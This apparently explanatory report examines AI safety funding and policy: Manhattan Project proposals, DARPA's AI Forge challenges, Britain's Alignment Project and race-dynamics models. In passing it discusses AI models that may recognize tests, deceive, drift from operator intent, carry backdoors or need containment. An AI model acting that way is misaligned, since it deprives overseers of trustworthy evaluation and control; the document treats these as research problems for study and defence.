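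Under the plan, Congress would let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies, according to The Washington Times (2024). The Pentagon would give the project a DX rating, the highest priority in the defense supply system, which moves an order ahead of other customers' orders. Neither measure addresses how to keep the resulting AI under control. The Commission stressed partnerships with companies but offered no specific investment strategies, Anna Tong of Reuters noted in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*. In *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, Lovely called the evidence behind the recommendation threadbare and relayed a remark that it was telling the Commission hadn't called its plan an Apollo Project.

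Two commissioners, Randall Schriver and Michael Kuiken, were still discussing the Commission's call the following February, in Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025). They were chair and vice chair by November 2026, when the Commission published its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), which has a chapter on China's bid to control AI technology from chips to model weights.

| Proposal | What the project should produce | What should happen with the most powerful models |
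|---|---|---|
| Hammond, Foundation for American Innovation | Early knowledge of dangerous capabilities, and ways to control them | The government and companies build them in isolation and study them |
| Rosenblatt, Las Vegas Review-Journal | Breakthroughs in alignment and a lasting American lead | American developers keep building them, with more work on alignment |
| Aguirre | Powerful tools that people can control | Nobody builds them until people know how to do so safely |
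| *Manhattan project for aligned AI* | An aligned AGI | A late, very large project builds one from an existing roadmap |
| US-China Economic and Security Review Commission | AGI before China has it | The United States builds them as fast as it can |

Hammond and the Commission differ most in their aims, but their projects would look fairly similar in practice. Both would need vast data centers, the same few scientists, and training runs at or beyond the limit of what companies can do. Hammond would study a dangerous model in isolation, while the Commission wants the United States to have AGI as a capability. If a rival seemed close to AGI, a president who had such an isolated model might well decide to use it. Aguirre's proposal is safer in this respect because there would be no such model to use, but it also depends most on agreements that no government has yet made.

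Federal officials have so far used the name much as the Commission did. The Energy Department, which Hammond had suggested putting in charge of safety, posted that AI was "the next Manhattan Project" and that the United States would win, according to Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

### Whether money could buy alignment

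By 1942 physicists were confident that enough uranium-235 would make a bomb. According to a commenter on the forum post, they still had to find out only how much a bomb needed and how fast factories could separate it from ordinary uranium. If a bomb needed 60 kilograms, for example, and factories produced 20 kilograms a year, the first bomb would take three years. Early estimates of the amount needed varied tenfold, which implied anything from one year to ten, but few doubted that the project would eventually succeed. The United States dropped the uranium bomb on Hiroshima without having tested the design.

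This makes the project sound simpler than it was, because the plutonium bomb required a new and difficult design, which the scientists did test. But the commenter describes plutonium as a gamble to save time, and the uranium bomb would have worked without it. No one can do a similar division for alignment, because no one knows how much research it needs or what unit to measure it in.

It is also hard to tell when researchers have succeeded. Detonating a bomb shows whether it works, but an AI that behaves well in every test may be aligned or may have recognized the tests. Hammond hopes to catch an unfriendly AI in the act, which works only if it misbehaves in the laboratory. Advocates also disagree about the goal. Rosenblatt wants AI that serves American values and interests, while Aguirre warns that even AI that reliably follows instructions could concentrate power in a few companies.

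Smaller goals are easier to define. In 2023 OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2, a much older and smaller model. According to Hammond, it explained only 1,000 of 307,200 well, or about 0.3%. A program could aim to raise that to 50% in five years, and its success would be easy to measure. But most of the well-explained neurons weren't very interesting. The interesting ones tended to do several jobs at once, and it wasn't clear that individual neurons had distinct meanings. The program might therefore meet its target without revealing much about whether a model was safe.

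Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, propose a more general test of whether a field is ready for a Manhattan Project. They wrote it for AGI, but it applies just as well to alignment. A problem has a large "surface area" if people can divide it into well-defined parts and work on many of them at once. A field reaches its "runway" when the surface area is large enough that a huge increase in funding could finish the job within several years. Before then, money achieves little. They argue that the United States could have spent 40% of its national income on the military uses of nuclear physics in 1932 and still had no bomb by 1935. DARPA made a smaller mistake of this kind with its Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $100 million a year from 1983 to 1993 trying to build something like AGI, long before anyone knew how.

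Levin and Maas list six signs that a field is near its runway:

- a set of sub-problems whose solutions would add up to a solution of the whole
- a known relationship between resources and results
- progress that depends more on equipment than on brilliant ideas
- several approaches that researchers can try in parallel
- quick feedback from experiments
- laboratories and governments that act as if they know how to use far more money

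Alignment best meets the criterion of parallel approaches, since researchers already pursue several and Rosenblatt's program would essentially fund more. It is weakest on sub-problems and on the relationship between resources and results. The forum post's author could not see a roadmap, and no formula predicts how much safer AI would become if a government doubled the budget. Something close to such a formula exists for capabilities. Aguirre notes that researchers have tested "scaling laws" that connect the computing power used in training to how capable a model becomes.

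Researchers can test a safety idea on today's models within days, but they can't see how it works on a model much more capable than its overseers until somebody builds one. The best argument for Hammond's oversized training runs is that they would give researchers that feedback earlier and behind an air gap.

The last sign has changed dramatically since 2020, when Levin and Maas doubted that AGI was on its runway partly because no AI laboratory had a multibillion-dollar annual budget. Companies now spend enough to meet that measure, although investors can be wrong. Alignment has had no similar increase in funding, and Representative Obernolte's doubt about how much CAISI would need is close to what Levin and Maas would expect in a field that isn't ready.

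A government can probably buy capability more predictably than it can buy alignment. This is a serious problem for any project that pursues both, because managers with a deadline need progress to report and will tend to direct additional funding where they are surest of getting it. AI systems that can do research may improve the odds for alignment, because a laboratory could then produce more research by buying more computing time. But people would have to trust alignment research done by systems whose own alignment is in doubt.

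### What remains of the analogy

In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, the political scientist Rebecca Gibbons (2026) argues that nuclear analogies are steering AI policy off course. She names the Manhattan Project framing as one of three aspects of the comparison that analysts have neglected. She finds some value in the comparison, because a president can order a nuclear launch alone and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that could eventually harm millions. Both arrangements put too much responsibility on one person. But most of the harm from a released model comes later, when other people use it maliciously, and nuclear weapons have no equivalent of a public release. Gibbons wants the government to have space and time to deal with the many threats from advanced AI.

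A crash program seems a poor way to get either. Hammond could reply that his project would give officials time by warning them of dangers years in advance. That was a fair answer when the government could still hope to get ahead of the companies for a few billion dollars.

Other critics focus on who is in charge. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* points out that the federal government started the bomb project, oversaw all of it and understood the science. With AI, most of the expertise is in private companies. The historian Adam Tooze, in *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد* ("AI is not the new Manhattan Project"), adds that the leading figures today are businesspeople with enormous conflicts of interest. He also says the Trump administration strongly opposes the era of government-funded science that the Manhattan Project launched. These are good reasons to doubt that the present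 government could run Hammond's project, even if its design were sound.

Defenders of the analogy can concede almost all of this. Hammond calls it imperfect and uses it mainly to distinguish his plan from a pause. Levin and Maas see massive funding and strategic urgency as the essential similarities, and say a modern project wouldn't have to gather its scientists in a remote laboratory. Hatz also found that scholars often use nuclear history for purposes that don't require AI to resemble a bomb, such as getting a hearing for ambitious proposals that people would otherwise dismiss. The Manhattan Project is familiar even to legislators who have never heard of interpretability.

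This argument defends the name well but the plan less well, because urgency is a reason to spend money but doesn't make a field ready to use it. A realistic safety budget is closer in scale to that of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. Levin and Maas put the cost of building it at about $475 million a year, and of operating it at more than $1 billion a year. A billion-dollar alignment program would therefore cost about as much as running a large physics laboratory, which several countries pay for together and which needs no wartime secrecy.

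If alignment lacks a roadmap, it makes sense to first fund the research that might produce one. *Manhattan project for aligned AI* recommends work that clarifies how AI could become dangerous and narrows down the approaches worth scaling up later. Much of this work needs small teams with different ideas and enough computing power to test them. Hammond mentions in one sentence that his project could distribute its research money through DARPA-style projects and competitions. This may suit the current state of alignment research better than anything else in his plan.

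## Safety research funded through DARPA

Since Hammond published his plan, DARPA has started AI Forge, a program on many of the same problems. DARPA opened it to universities in June 2026, and it will fund research on interpretability, control and robustness. Much of this is alignment research, though DARPA doesn't call it that. The program is therefore the most direct evidence so far on whether presenting AI safety as a security issue can bring defense money to safety research.

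### How a DARPA program works

A DARPA-style program is a fixed-term portfolio of research contracts under one manager, at DARPA or an agency built like it. DARPA recruits its managers from universities, companies and the armed forces, usually for three to five years. For each program they propose, managers must answer questions that George Heilmeier drew up as the agency's director in the mid-1970s. They must explain, without jargon, what they are trying to do, how people do it now, why a new approach might succeed, what it would cost, and which midterm and final tests would show whether it is working.

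Once DARPA approves a program, outside teams compete for contracts. A typical program lasts three to five years and is split into phases, with milestones such as a minimum score on a shared test. The program manager can drop a team that misses its milestones and give the money to another. Managers also have more freedom than most civilian grant-makers. They can fund a proposal that a review panel would have rejected, or pay for several incompatible approaches to one problem to see which works.

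A DARPA program ends when its contracts run out, so unlike Hammond's project, it doesn't need anyone to close it. Heilmeier's exams are harder to apply to alignment, because test results there are hard to trust. A manager who needs a score that can improve within a year or two will be tempted to fund the parts of the problem that are easiest to measure, which may not be the most important.

DARPA has already finished one program on a safety problem with a usable test, called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD). It announced GARD in 2019, after researchers found that a few stickers on a stop sign could make an image-recognition system misread it. Most defenses worked against one kind of attack but failed against others. DARPA paid some teams, including one led by Intel and Georgia Tech, to develop more general defenses, and others to build the tests. Testing a defense was simple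 in principle, since evaluators could attack the defended system and measure how often it still gave the right answer.

GARD's teams released their testing tools to the public, so civilian researchers could use them, and in 2024 DARPA began handing the results to the Pentagon office that promotes the use of AI. The program didn't produce the guarantee in its name, but the tools were probably still worth having. While GARD was running, the field moved on to different systems. Robustness is one of AI Forge's three subjects, and DARPA now worries about attacks on generative models and AI agents as well as the subtle changes to data that GARD mainly studied.

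### How AI Forge chose its problems

DARPA's guide for university applicants, *AI Forge*, notes that the AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that DARPA run the program with CAISI and the National Science Foundation (NSF). The NSF is a civilian agency that funds much of the country's university research.

In January 2026 DARPA held a workshop for eight leading AI companies, chief AI officers from more than fifteen defense and intelligence agencies, and other government officials. They agreed on which problems the program should tackle. DARPA also consulted the people who wrote the action plan. DARPA's list of attendees does not include universities, which will do the research, so academics will mainly influence how the problems are solved.

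On June 1, 2026, DARPA published the resulting fifteen challenges, five in each of the three areas. It plans to update them every six months, which is sensible because a two-year-old research plan in this field may concern models that nobody uses anymore. The first update is therefore due around December 2026, probably before any project has produced results.

DARPA justifies the public spending by arguing that national security agencies have needs that AI companies have little commercial reason to meet. For example, an AI system may have to act faster than a person can supervise it, or work with old military equipment and pass strict certification. In slides for a conference talk, Marge (2026), the program's manager, says the market won't solve the problem by itself. He says companies have enormous computing power but a narrow focus, while universities study a much wider range of questions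 with much less computing power. AI Forge is supposed to give universities access to the companies' models and to computing on the companies' scale.

The same day, DARPA asked universities what they could do. *AI Forge Program* (2026), its formal request for information, gave them three weeks to reply and allowed one response per university, which a senior administrator had to approve. DARPA later announced that it had received nearly 130 responses. They described staff, facilities and interests, and DARPA couldn't turn any of them into a contract. The responses show that American universities want the money, but are little evidence of how many good projects they have ready.

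The projects, which DARPA calls Project Ventures, will last up to a year and cost from $750,000 to $3 million or more. DARPA expects to make several awards in each year of the program. Teams must share their intellectual property with the other participants, "preferably under liberal open-source licensing", and DARPA told universities that couldn't accept shared ownership not to reply. DARPA also asked each university whether it could handle classified research, but this doesn't mean that the projects will be classified.

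### The fifteen challenges

The table shows how much of AI Forge is safety research in the civilian sense. A challenge is "civilian" if an alignment researcher with no military customer would probably have picked the same problem. It is "military" if its central trade-off makes sense mainly for a mission that has to continue under attack, and "mixed" if it combines a problem of general interest with some other aim. The table quotes the DARPA wording on which each label is based.

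| Area | Challenge | Class | Deciding words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Finding the internal causes of a model's behavior | Civilian | "which internal mechanisms cause a decision" |
| Interpretability | Explaining failures that develop over many steps | Civilian | "isolate the root causes" |
| Interpretability | Automating explanations | Civilian | "fluent but unfaithful narratives" |
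| Interpretability | Understanding AI agents | Civilian | "Why did the system take this sequence of actions?" |
| Interpretability | Evaluating AI that does science | Mixed | "even when they surpass human expertise", but also "to accelerate scientific discovery" |
| Control | Models that follow intent and know when to ask for help | Civilian | "failures of intent" |
| Control | Tracing where a system's parts came from | Mixed | "generated by other AI agents", but also "a rapid deployment tempo" |
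| Control | Containing agents | Mixed | "may not be inherently trustworthy", but also "different classification levels" |
| Control | Correcting agents while they work | Mixed | "deviates from operator intent", but also "without disrupting fast-paced mission operations" |
| Control | Tests that predict real behavior | Civilian | "probe for deception and goal drift" |
| Robustness | Resisting corrupted training data | Civilian | "detect the effects of backdoors" |
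| Robustness | Resisting attackers that adapt | Mixed | "AI-enabled adversaries", but also "preserving mission performance" |
| Robustness | Protecting groups of agents | Military | "achieve its primary mission objectives even when parts of the system are compromised" |
| Robustness | Protecting systems that keep learning | Military | "the operational benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks" |
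| Robustness | Measuring robustness | Mixed | "uniform metrics", but also "in national security contexts" |

By this count, seven challenges are civilian, six are mixed and two are military. The first control challenge is the clearest example of alignment research. It concerns models whose training objective fails to capture what people wanted, and models that learn behavior in training that goes badly wrong in a new situation. DARPA wants models to recognize the limits of their competence and ask a person for help when the stakes are high. The fifth has a military title, "Predictive Evaluation for Mission Assurance", but it addresses a worry that civilian laboratories share, that capable agents may learn to recognize a test.

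The mixed cases differ in how much their military requirements would change the research. For containment, DARPA assumes that an agent's goals may have diverged from its users' goals. It also wants to stop the agent from carrying secrets from one classification level to another. Hospitals have a similar problem with patient records, so most of this research would probably transfer to civilian use. Research on correcting agents while they work is harder to transfer. A civilian operator who sees an agent misbehaving can usually stop it and investigate. DARPA also wants to be able to pause an agent, but without interrupting a fast-moving operation, and a method that meets that demand may sacrifice some caution for speed.

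One challenge is mixed for a different reason. It addresses an old alignment problem, how to judge scientific work that is beyond human experts, and almost nothing in DARPA's description is specific to war. But it is also meant to advance AI systems that can plan and carry out research, so a team could make such a system better at science while adding little to anyone's ability to check its work.

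In the two military challenges, DARPA has already made choices that an alignment researcher would want to debate. If an enemy takes over some agents in a group, the safest civilian response is often to shut down the whole group, but DARPA wants the remaining agents to finish the mission. Continual learning, in which a system keeps learning from new data while in use, raises a more general problem because a model that keeps changing may no longer behave like the one that passed its safety tests. DARPA recognizes the danger of an enemy feeding the system bad data, but treats the decision to use continual learning as settled.

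Some of these classifications could reasonably change. Corrupted training data is primarily a security problem, because somebody has to corrupt it. It counts as civilian here because a hidden behavior that ordinary tests miss is dangerous whether an enemy or an accident put it in the model. Someone who disagreed, and who also thought that tracing long failures was mainly about military accountability, would count five civilian challenges, eight mixed ones and still only two military ones.

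None of the fifteen titles contains "alignment" or "safety", so someone searching defense programs for "alignment" could miss the program that comes closest to it. DARPA defines AI control as "techniques for building AI systems that reliably execute human intent", which is close to what most researchers mean by alignment. Safety researchers usually reserve "AI control" for preventing harm from a system even if it is misaligned, and DARPA's control challenges cover both. In the individual challenges, the human whose intent matters is usually the "operator", who in this program will mostly work for the military or an intelligence agency.

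### What $40 million would buy

A Pentagon press release of October 8, 2026 gives the only total for AI Forge. It lists "AI Forge ($40 million)" among the subjects on which the Pentagon and NSF want to work together. The St Kitts Nevis Observer reprints the release as *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age* ("Department of War" is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department). MeriTalk's *Pentagon Plans Research Talent Exchange With DOE’s Genesis Mission* repeats the figure. Neither article gives the number of years it covers or each agency's share.

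Fifty projects would cost $37.5 million at $750,000 each and $150 million at $3 million each. $40 million would cover all fifty at the lower price, with $2.5 million left for running the program, but only thirteen at the higher price.

DARPA speaks of "several" awards a year, which suggests that the money has to last for some time. Spending the whole $40 million in one year would take at least thirteen awards unless some cost more than $3 million, and most people would call that more than several. If the money covered four years, DARPA would have $10 million a year, enough for about five projects at $1.9 million, the middle of the range. At that pace it would need ten years to reach fifty projects.

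The sum is a real gain for the field, at four times CAISI's annual budget, but it is about 1% of what DARPA spends in a year and less than a thousandth of the $46 billion that the administration requested for AI infrastructure. If DARPA divided it evenly among the fifteen challenges, the seven civilian ones would get $18.7 million in total, the mixed ones $16 million and the military ones $5.3 million. DARPA doesn't have to divide it that way, and a few large projects could easily shift the balance toward civilian or military work. The sum also excludes any computing time and model access that the companies contribute, which could be worth more than the grant for some projects.

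A nonprofit will administer the program, and universities, companies and government officials will together choose, fund and manage the projects. At DARPA, the program manager normally has most of that power. The nonprofit appears to be Riverside Research, which does scientific work for the military and intelligence agencies. On the program's site at GovSignals, a government contracting platform, Riverside Research sends the calls for proposals to member universities and passes their submissions to a governing council, which decides who may present at a "Pitch Day". The site listed 129 participating institutions in late August 2026 but no active projects. DARPA had announced no awards on its own page for the program by late October.

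Fifteen months after the AI Action Plan, treating AI safety as a national security issue had produced a research agenda, a selection process and a modest sum of money, but DARPA had not announced any funded research. That is slow by the standards of AI, though not for a new federal program. DARPA seems to know this, since it asked universities whether they had ever signed a government subcontract within thirty days of selection and which legal terms usually delayed them.

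### Britain's Alignment Project

In July 2025, the same month as the AI Action Plan, Britain started a similar effort but put a civilian body in charge. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the government's science and technology department, launched the Alignment Project with just over £15 million. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes how new partners later raised the total to £27 million and the institute chose its first 60 projects. It made those choices before the summer of 2026, when DARPA was still asking universities about their facilities.

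The average is £450,000 per project, or about $600,000 at $1.33 to the pound, which is below AI Forge's minimum. The whole fund is worth about $36 million, close to the Pentagon's figure for AI Forge, but Britain has spread its money over many more projects. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, and recipients could also get computing time and advice from the institute's own alignment researchers. A £50,000 grant might support one theorist for some months.

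The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It judged them on relevance, feasibility, innovation, the team's skills, and whether anyone could act on the results. It shortlisted 101, about one in eight, and helped those applicants improve their plans before outside experts and a moderation board reviewed them. Of the shortlisted proposals, 41 received no grant. Funding them all at the average grant size would have cost £18.5 million, or roughly $25 million. Some presumably deserved to be rejected, but with 41 left unfunded, the field could probably have used at least a somewhat larger fund right away, though this doesn't show whether it could have used a budget in the billions.

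The British fund isn't independent of the AI industry either. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, a fifth of the total, and other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, charities, and the Canadian and Australian governments. This complicates DARPA's argument that companies neglect such problems, since OpenAI evidently thinks some outside alignment research is worth paying for. But £5.6 million is a tiny sum for a company of its size, and companies often have no commercial reason to collect the evidence a military agency wants about its own uses of a system. DARPA's argument is strongest for the military and mixed challenges and weaker for the civilian ones, where its money may partly replace what companies or other funders would have spent.

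Civilian control has not made the funding steadier either. When UK AISI announced the grants, it promised to open the next round that summer. It now considers a similar program unlikely in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. A student who planned a doctorate around the second round would have been no better off than one relying on a one-year DARPA project.

### Who gets the money

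AI Forge will favor American universities experienced in working with the government. DARPA expects to require lead investigators and other key staff to be U.S. citizens or permanent residents. This could exclude some of the best-qualified people, since many AI researchers at American universities are on temporary visas. The agency also asked about existing partnerships with defense contractors and past success in turning research into products or military programs. It wasn't scoring the answers, but a mathematics department without defense contracts would have had little to report, even if it had a good idea.

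The projects will also have to be short. In a year, an established group can test an idea on a large model, and AI Forge's access to the companies' models could make that year very productive. But a year is too short to train a new researcher, and a team that needs that long to work out what its question means has little to offer on Pitch Day. The money will therefore probably go to work whose next step is already clear. That's a reasonable way to fund interpretability tools or better tests, but alignment also needs people to develop the roadmap it lacks.

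The Alignment Project selects more for ideas, and accepts them from almost any field or country. One of its grants went to LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded. LawZero is developing an AI system that separates proposing hypotheses from checking them, and trains the checker to have as little agency as possible. LawZero couldn't lead an AI Forge project because it is based in Montreal and isn't a university.

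The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying how rules and incentives could control AI systems, and what happens when designers can make an AI forget things. Their universities would be eligible for AI Forge. The challenge closest to their work is protecting groups of agents, for which DARPA wants "incentive structures that can resist manipulation". To fit it, the economists would have to turn a general theory of safety and capability into a defense against agents under enemy control.

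Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford want to predict what kind of model a training run will produce, and eventually to steer training away from misaligned models. This goal fits AI Forge's first control challenge fairly well, and large-scale computing would help because their method still needs testing at a meaningful scale. They might well do better under DARPA than under a British grant. The larger AI Forge budgets would suit an experiment like theirs if they could present results within the year.

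Unlike a civilian fund, DARPA also offers AI companies "national security credibility" and a chance to influence how the government will verify future AI systems. It expects the research to speed up the adoption of AI, too. These incentives may persuade companies to share models and computing power that they would otherwise withhold from outside researchers. They also give the companies a commercial interest in which problems the program treats as urgent, and the companies were present when DARPA decided on the first list of problems.

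## How the security framing can speed up an AI race

A $40 million program such as AI Forge is unlikely to alarm the Chinese government, but a program a hundred times larger that the president announced as a matter of national survival might well. If it also had the sealed data centers that Hammond wanted, Chinese officials could tell from satellite photographs that the Americans were building something enormous, but not whether the people inside were studying a dangerous model or preparing to use one. They would have to plan for the worse possibility.

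Race dynamics are the pressure on rivals to take fewer precautions because each fears that the other will get there first. A national security framing could trigger them in four steps. Politicians claim that a rival's AI threatens the nation, and Congress funds a national program in response. The rival's leaders see the program and decide that they need one too. Managers on both sides then drop precautions that slow them down. None of these steps is certain. China would hardly mind if DARPA paid for better safety tests and published them, and a warning about loss of control need not mention a rival. But American officials, including the head of the Super Intelligence Force, have so far been persuaded mainly by the claim that another country might get ahead.

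### How enmity reduces caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of the last step, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. The teams could be companies or countries.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *n* | The number of teams |
| *c* | A team's capability, a random number between 0 and μ |
| μ | The highest possible capability, which sets how much skill matters compared with cutting corners |
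| *s* | The precautions a team takes, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety) |
| *e* | Enmity, or how much a team minds a rival's success, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster) |

Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI then works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team gets 1 point if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's does, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

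Suppose there are two teams, μ is 1, enmity is at its maximum of 1, and neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. Both start with precautions of 0.8. If one team cuts its precautions by 0.01, its chance of finishing first rises by 0.01. Finishing first is worth 0.8 points, because the winning AI has a 0.8 chance of working, so the team gains 0.008. But the team already had an even chance of winning, and its AI is now 0.01 more likely to cause a disaster, so it also loses 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, and the rival has the same incentive, so both teams keep cutting until their precautions reach 0.5, where the gain and loss are equal.

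If enmity is only 0.2, the same cut gains a team 0.0016 but still loses it 0.005, so both teams end up taking every precaution. In general, teams that know nothing about capabilities choose *s* = μ/(*en*), capped at 1.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table gives the chance of disaster for two teams when μ is 1.

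| What the teams know | Precautions of the winning team | Risk when *e* = 0.2 | Risk when *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | μ/(*en*) | 0% | 50% |
| Their own capability | *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1) | 44% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | The winner's lead in capability, divided by *e* | 19% | 67% |

These percentages are not forecasts, since nobody has measured μ or *e* for real countries. But a national security framing is meant to change something closely resembling enmity. A politician who calls a Chinese superintelligence an existential threat to the United States is asking the public to treat *e* as close to 1. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials who think this way would accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI rather than fall behind, as some Cold Warriors believed they were "better dead than Red". They contrast this with the physicist Arthur Compton,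 who would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere.

A national program could also lower the risk by merging competing companies. Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging teams, but the benefit may not be enough to offset the extra enmity. With five companies and an enmity of 0.2, the risk is 0%, 54% and 39% in the three cases. If the companies combined into two national projects with an enmity of 1, the risk would be 50%, 67% and 67%.

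Better information can also increase the danger. With two hostile teams, the risk is lowest when nobody knows who is ahead, but each government's intelligence agencies would try hard to find out. When hostility is low, though, teams that know everything about each other are safer than teams that know only about themselves, because the leader can see that it has time to be careful.

### What the model leaves out

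Armstrong and colleagues point out several simplifications in their model. Every team has the same enmity toward every other, knowledge of capabilities is either complete or absent, and the teams go straight to the equilibrium instead of reacting to events. Teams also can't steal from each other, attack each other or decide not to build the AI. A team that takes every precaution is certain to succeed, which is optimistic when nobody knows how to align a very powerful system.

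The model leaves out the effect of safety research, which is its most important omission for anyone deciding how to fund that research. It assumes that a given precaution always slows a team by the same amount, but good alignment research might reduce the slowdown. Halving it would have the same effect in the formulas as doubling μ. With two teams and enmity at 1, the three risks would fall from 50%, 67% and 67% to 0%, 33% and 42%, so safety research would help a great deal even in a bitter race.

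Suppose that advocates could get the money for this research only by raising enmity from 0.2 to 1. Compared with a friendlier race without the research, the risk would stay at zero if no team knew any team's capability, including its own. It would fall from 44% to 33% if each team knew only its own capability, but rise from 19% to 42% if capabilities were public. So raising enmity to fund the research could reduce or increase the risk, even if the research worked very well. American and Chinese companies publish many of their models' test results, so the real situation is probably closer to the case where capabilities are public than to the one where nobody knows them.

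### Talking a race into existence

Countries that believe an AI race has begun may start cutting corners even if it hasn't. Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh warned about this in 2018, distinguishing the dangers of talking about an AI race from the dangers of running one and of somebody winning it. They thought talk alone could make governments feel insecure and make it harder for them to discuss safety with each other.

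ÓhÉigeartaigh has since said more bluntly that the story that China is racing the United States to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes him and adds that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies. Some of the lobbyists probably believe what they say. Either way, China may feel compelled to race if American policy assumes that it already is.

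Leicht's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* describes how the prediction that national security agencies will take over AI spreads domestically. Several groups have reasons to make it. Established AI developers can use close ties with the security services to keep out new competitors, and companies that sell AI to the military want more contracts. Safety advocates hope that Republicans who dislike regulating a commercial product will agree to make a strategic one reliable. Others hear the prediction and rewrite their own proposals to fit, until so much funding and policy is based on it that it comes true. By this account, people who seek defense money for AI safety say they are adapting to the takeover but help to bring it about.

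Writing the week after *Superintelligence Strategy* appeared, Leicht thought the government had done little. Defense contracts for AI were a tiny part of the military budget. When Trump presented Stargate, a $500 billion private investment in computing for OpenAI, he talked almost entirely about its civilian benefits and risks. The administration later requested tens of billions of dollars for AI infrastructure in the defense budget. The prophecy may have been fulfilling itself, or officials may simply have noticed that AI had become more powerful. Leicht accepts that sufficiently large gains in capability would make government intervention almost necessary, so we can't tell from events since he wrote how much the predictions contributed.

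His argument that the process is hard to reverse seems stronger. Once companies depend on defense contracts and the Pentagon has a budget line to protect, both will resist a return to civilian control, even if the rival turns out to be less of a threat than they thought.

### The case for a lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for competing hard in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. He expected superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage, even over countries with nuclear weapons, and feared that a dictatorship could use it to hold power permanently. He most feared that China would steal an AI capable of automating research just before AI began to improve itself rapidly. He therefore wanted the American government to take charge of the work and protect it much better than the companies had.

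He also thought winning would make the world safer. He believed researchers could solve alignment if they had enough time, and that a lead of one or two years would be enough but one or two months would not. As Rendall and colleagues report, he argued that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver" because the United States could give up part of its lead to do more alignment work. The country could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

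The race model partly supports him. When capabilities are public, the leading team takes precautions in proportion to its lead, but the same lead produces less caution as enmity rises. A lead of 0.2 is enough for complete safety when enmity is 0.2, but leads to only a fifth of full precautions when enmity is 1. A government would then need five times the lead to be equally careful, and voters agree to pay for the lead in the first place because they fear the rival.

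The political scientist Nathan Sears gave a historical reason to doubt that governments would use such a lead for safety. In his 2023 doctoral thesis, he asked why great powers so often fail to act on threats to all of humanity. His cases included international control of atomic energy, the spread and prohibition of nuclear weapons, biological weapons, nuclear winter, the ozone hole, climate change, biodiversity loss, and AI. In each serious failure, somebody had called for protecting humanity as a whole, but the great powers chose to protect themselves from one another.

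The negotiations over atomic energy after the Second World War show how a security framing can speed up a race. The United States, which already had the bomb, proposed international control of nuclear technology in the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union would not stop trying to build its own bomb until the Americans gave up theirs. Each government could recognize the shared danger and still see the other's advantage as the more urgent threat.

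Sears also found at least partial successes, on ozone, nuclear winter, biological weapons and the spread of nuclear weapons. The cases are few and very different from each other, and they don't show that national security language caused the failures. Intense rivalry could produce both the language and the failure. Replacing the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer was also much easier than giving up a weapon that might win a war would be.

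Gideon Futerman, a researcher at Oxford, used Sears's work to criticize Aschenbrenner. He argued that *Situational Awareness* treats China as the main threat, whereas people trying to protect humanity would see superintelligence as the main threat. The essays mention "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times. Word counts are crude evidence, but Aschenbrenner's own summary of his position also supports Futerman's argument. Its three principles are that superintelligence is a matter of national security, that America must lead, and that "we must not screw it up". Only the third concerns the danger from AI itself.

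Futerman's main objection is that once the United States was ahead, the government could use its lead to improve safety only if it stopped treating supremacy as essential to survival, after years of telling the public and its own agencies that it was. Security agencies can easily believe they are still in a race when they are not, as Americans did in the late 1950s when they wrongly thought the Soviet Union had more missiles. Futerman also complains that Aschenbrenner hardly considers a pause, which might be easier than he thinks if superintelligence does require a vast and expensive government project.

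Aschenbrenner's defenders ask what else could work if governments won't agree to a pause. Futerman concedes that international agreement is far from certain, but much safety policy, including technical standards, tests of new models and better protection against theft, can proceed through ordinary politics. This is a good answer for regulation, but it leaves open who would pay for a billion-dollar research program.

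Rendall and colleagues add that Aschenbrenner assumes China would neither attack before the United States reached superintelligence nor resist very effectively afterwards. He also assumes that the American government would want to use its lead to work on alignment, but they see little sign that the Trump administration wants to do so.

### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts for the sake of argument the two beliefs that make a race to superintelligence seem necessary, and argues that they are strong reasons not to race. The first is that superintelligence would give whoever gets it first a decisive military advantage. The second is that governments understand this and act rationally to survive.

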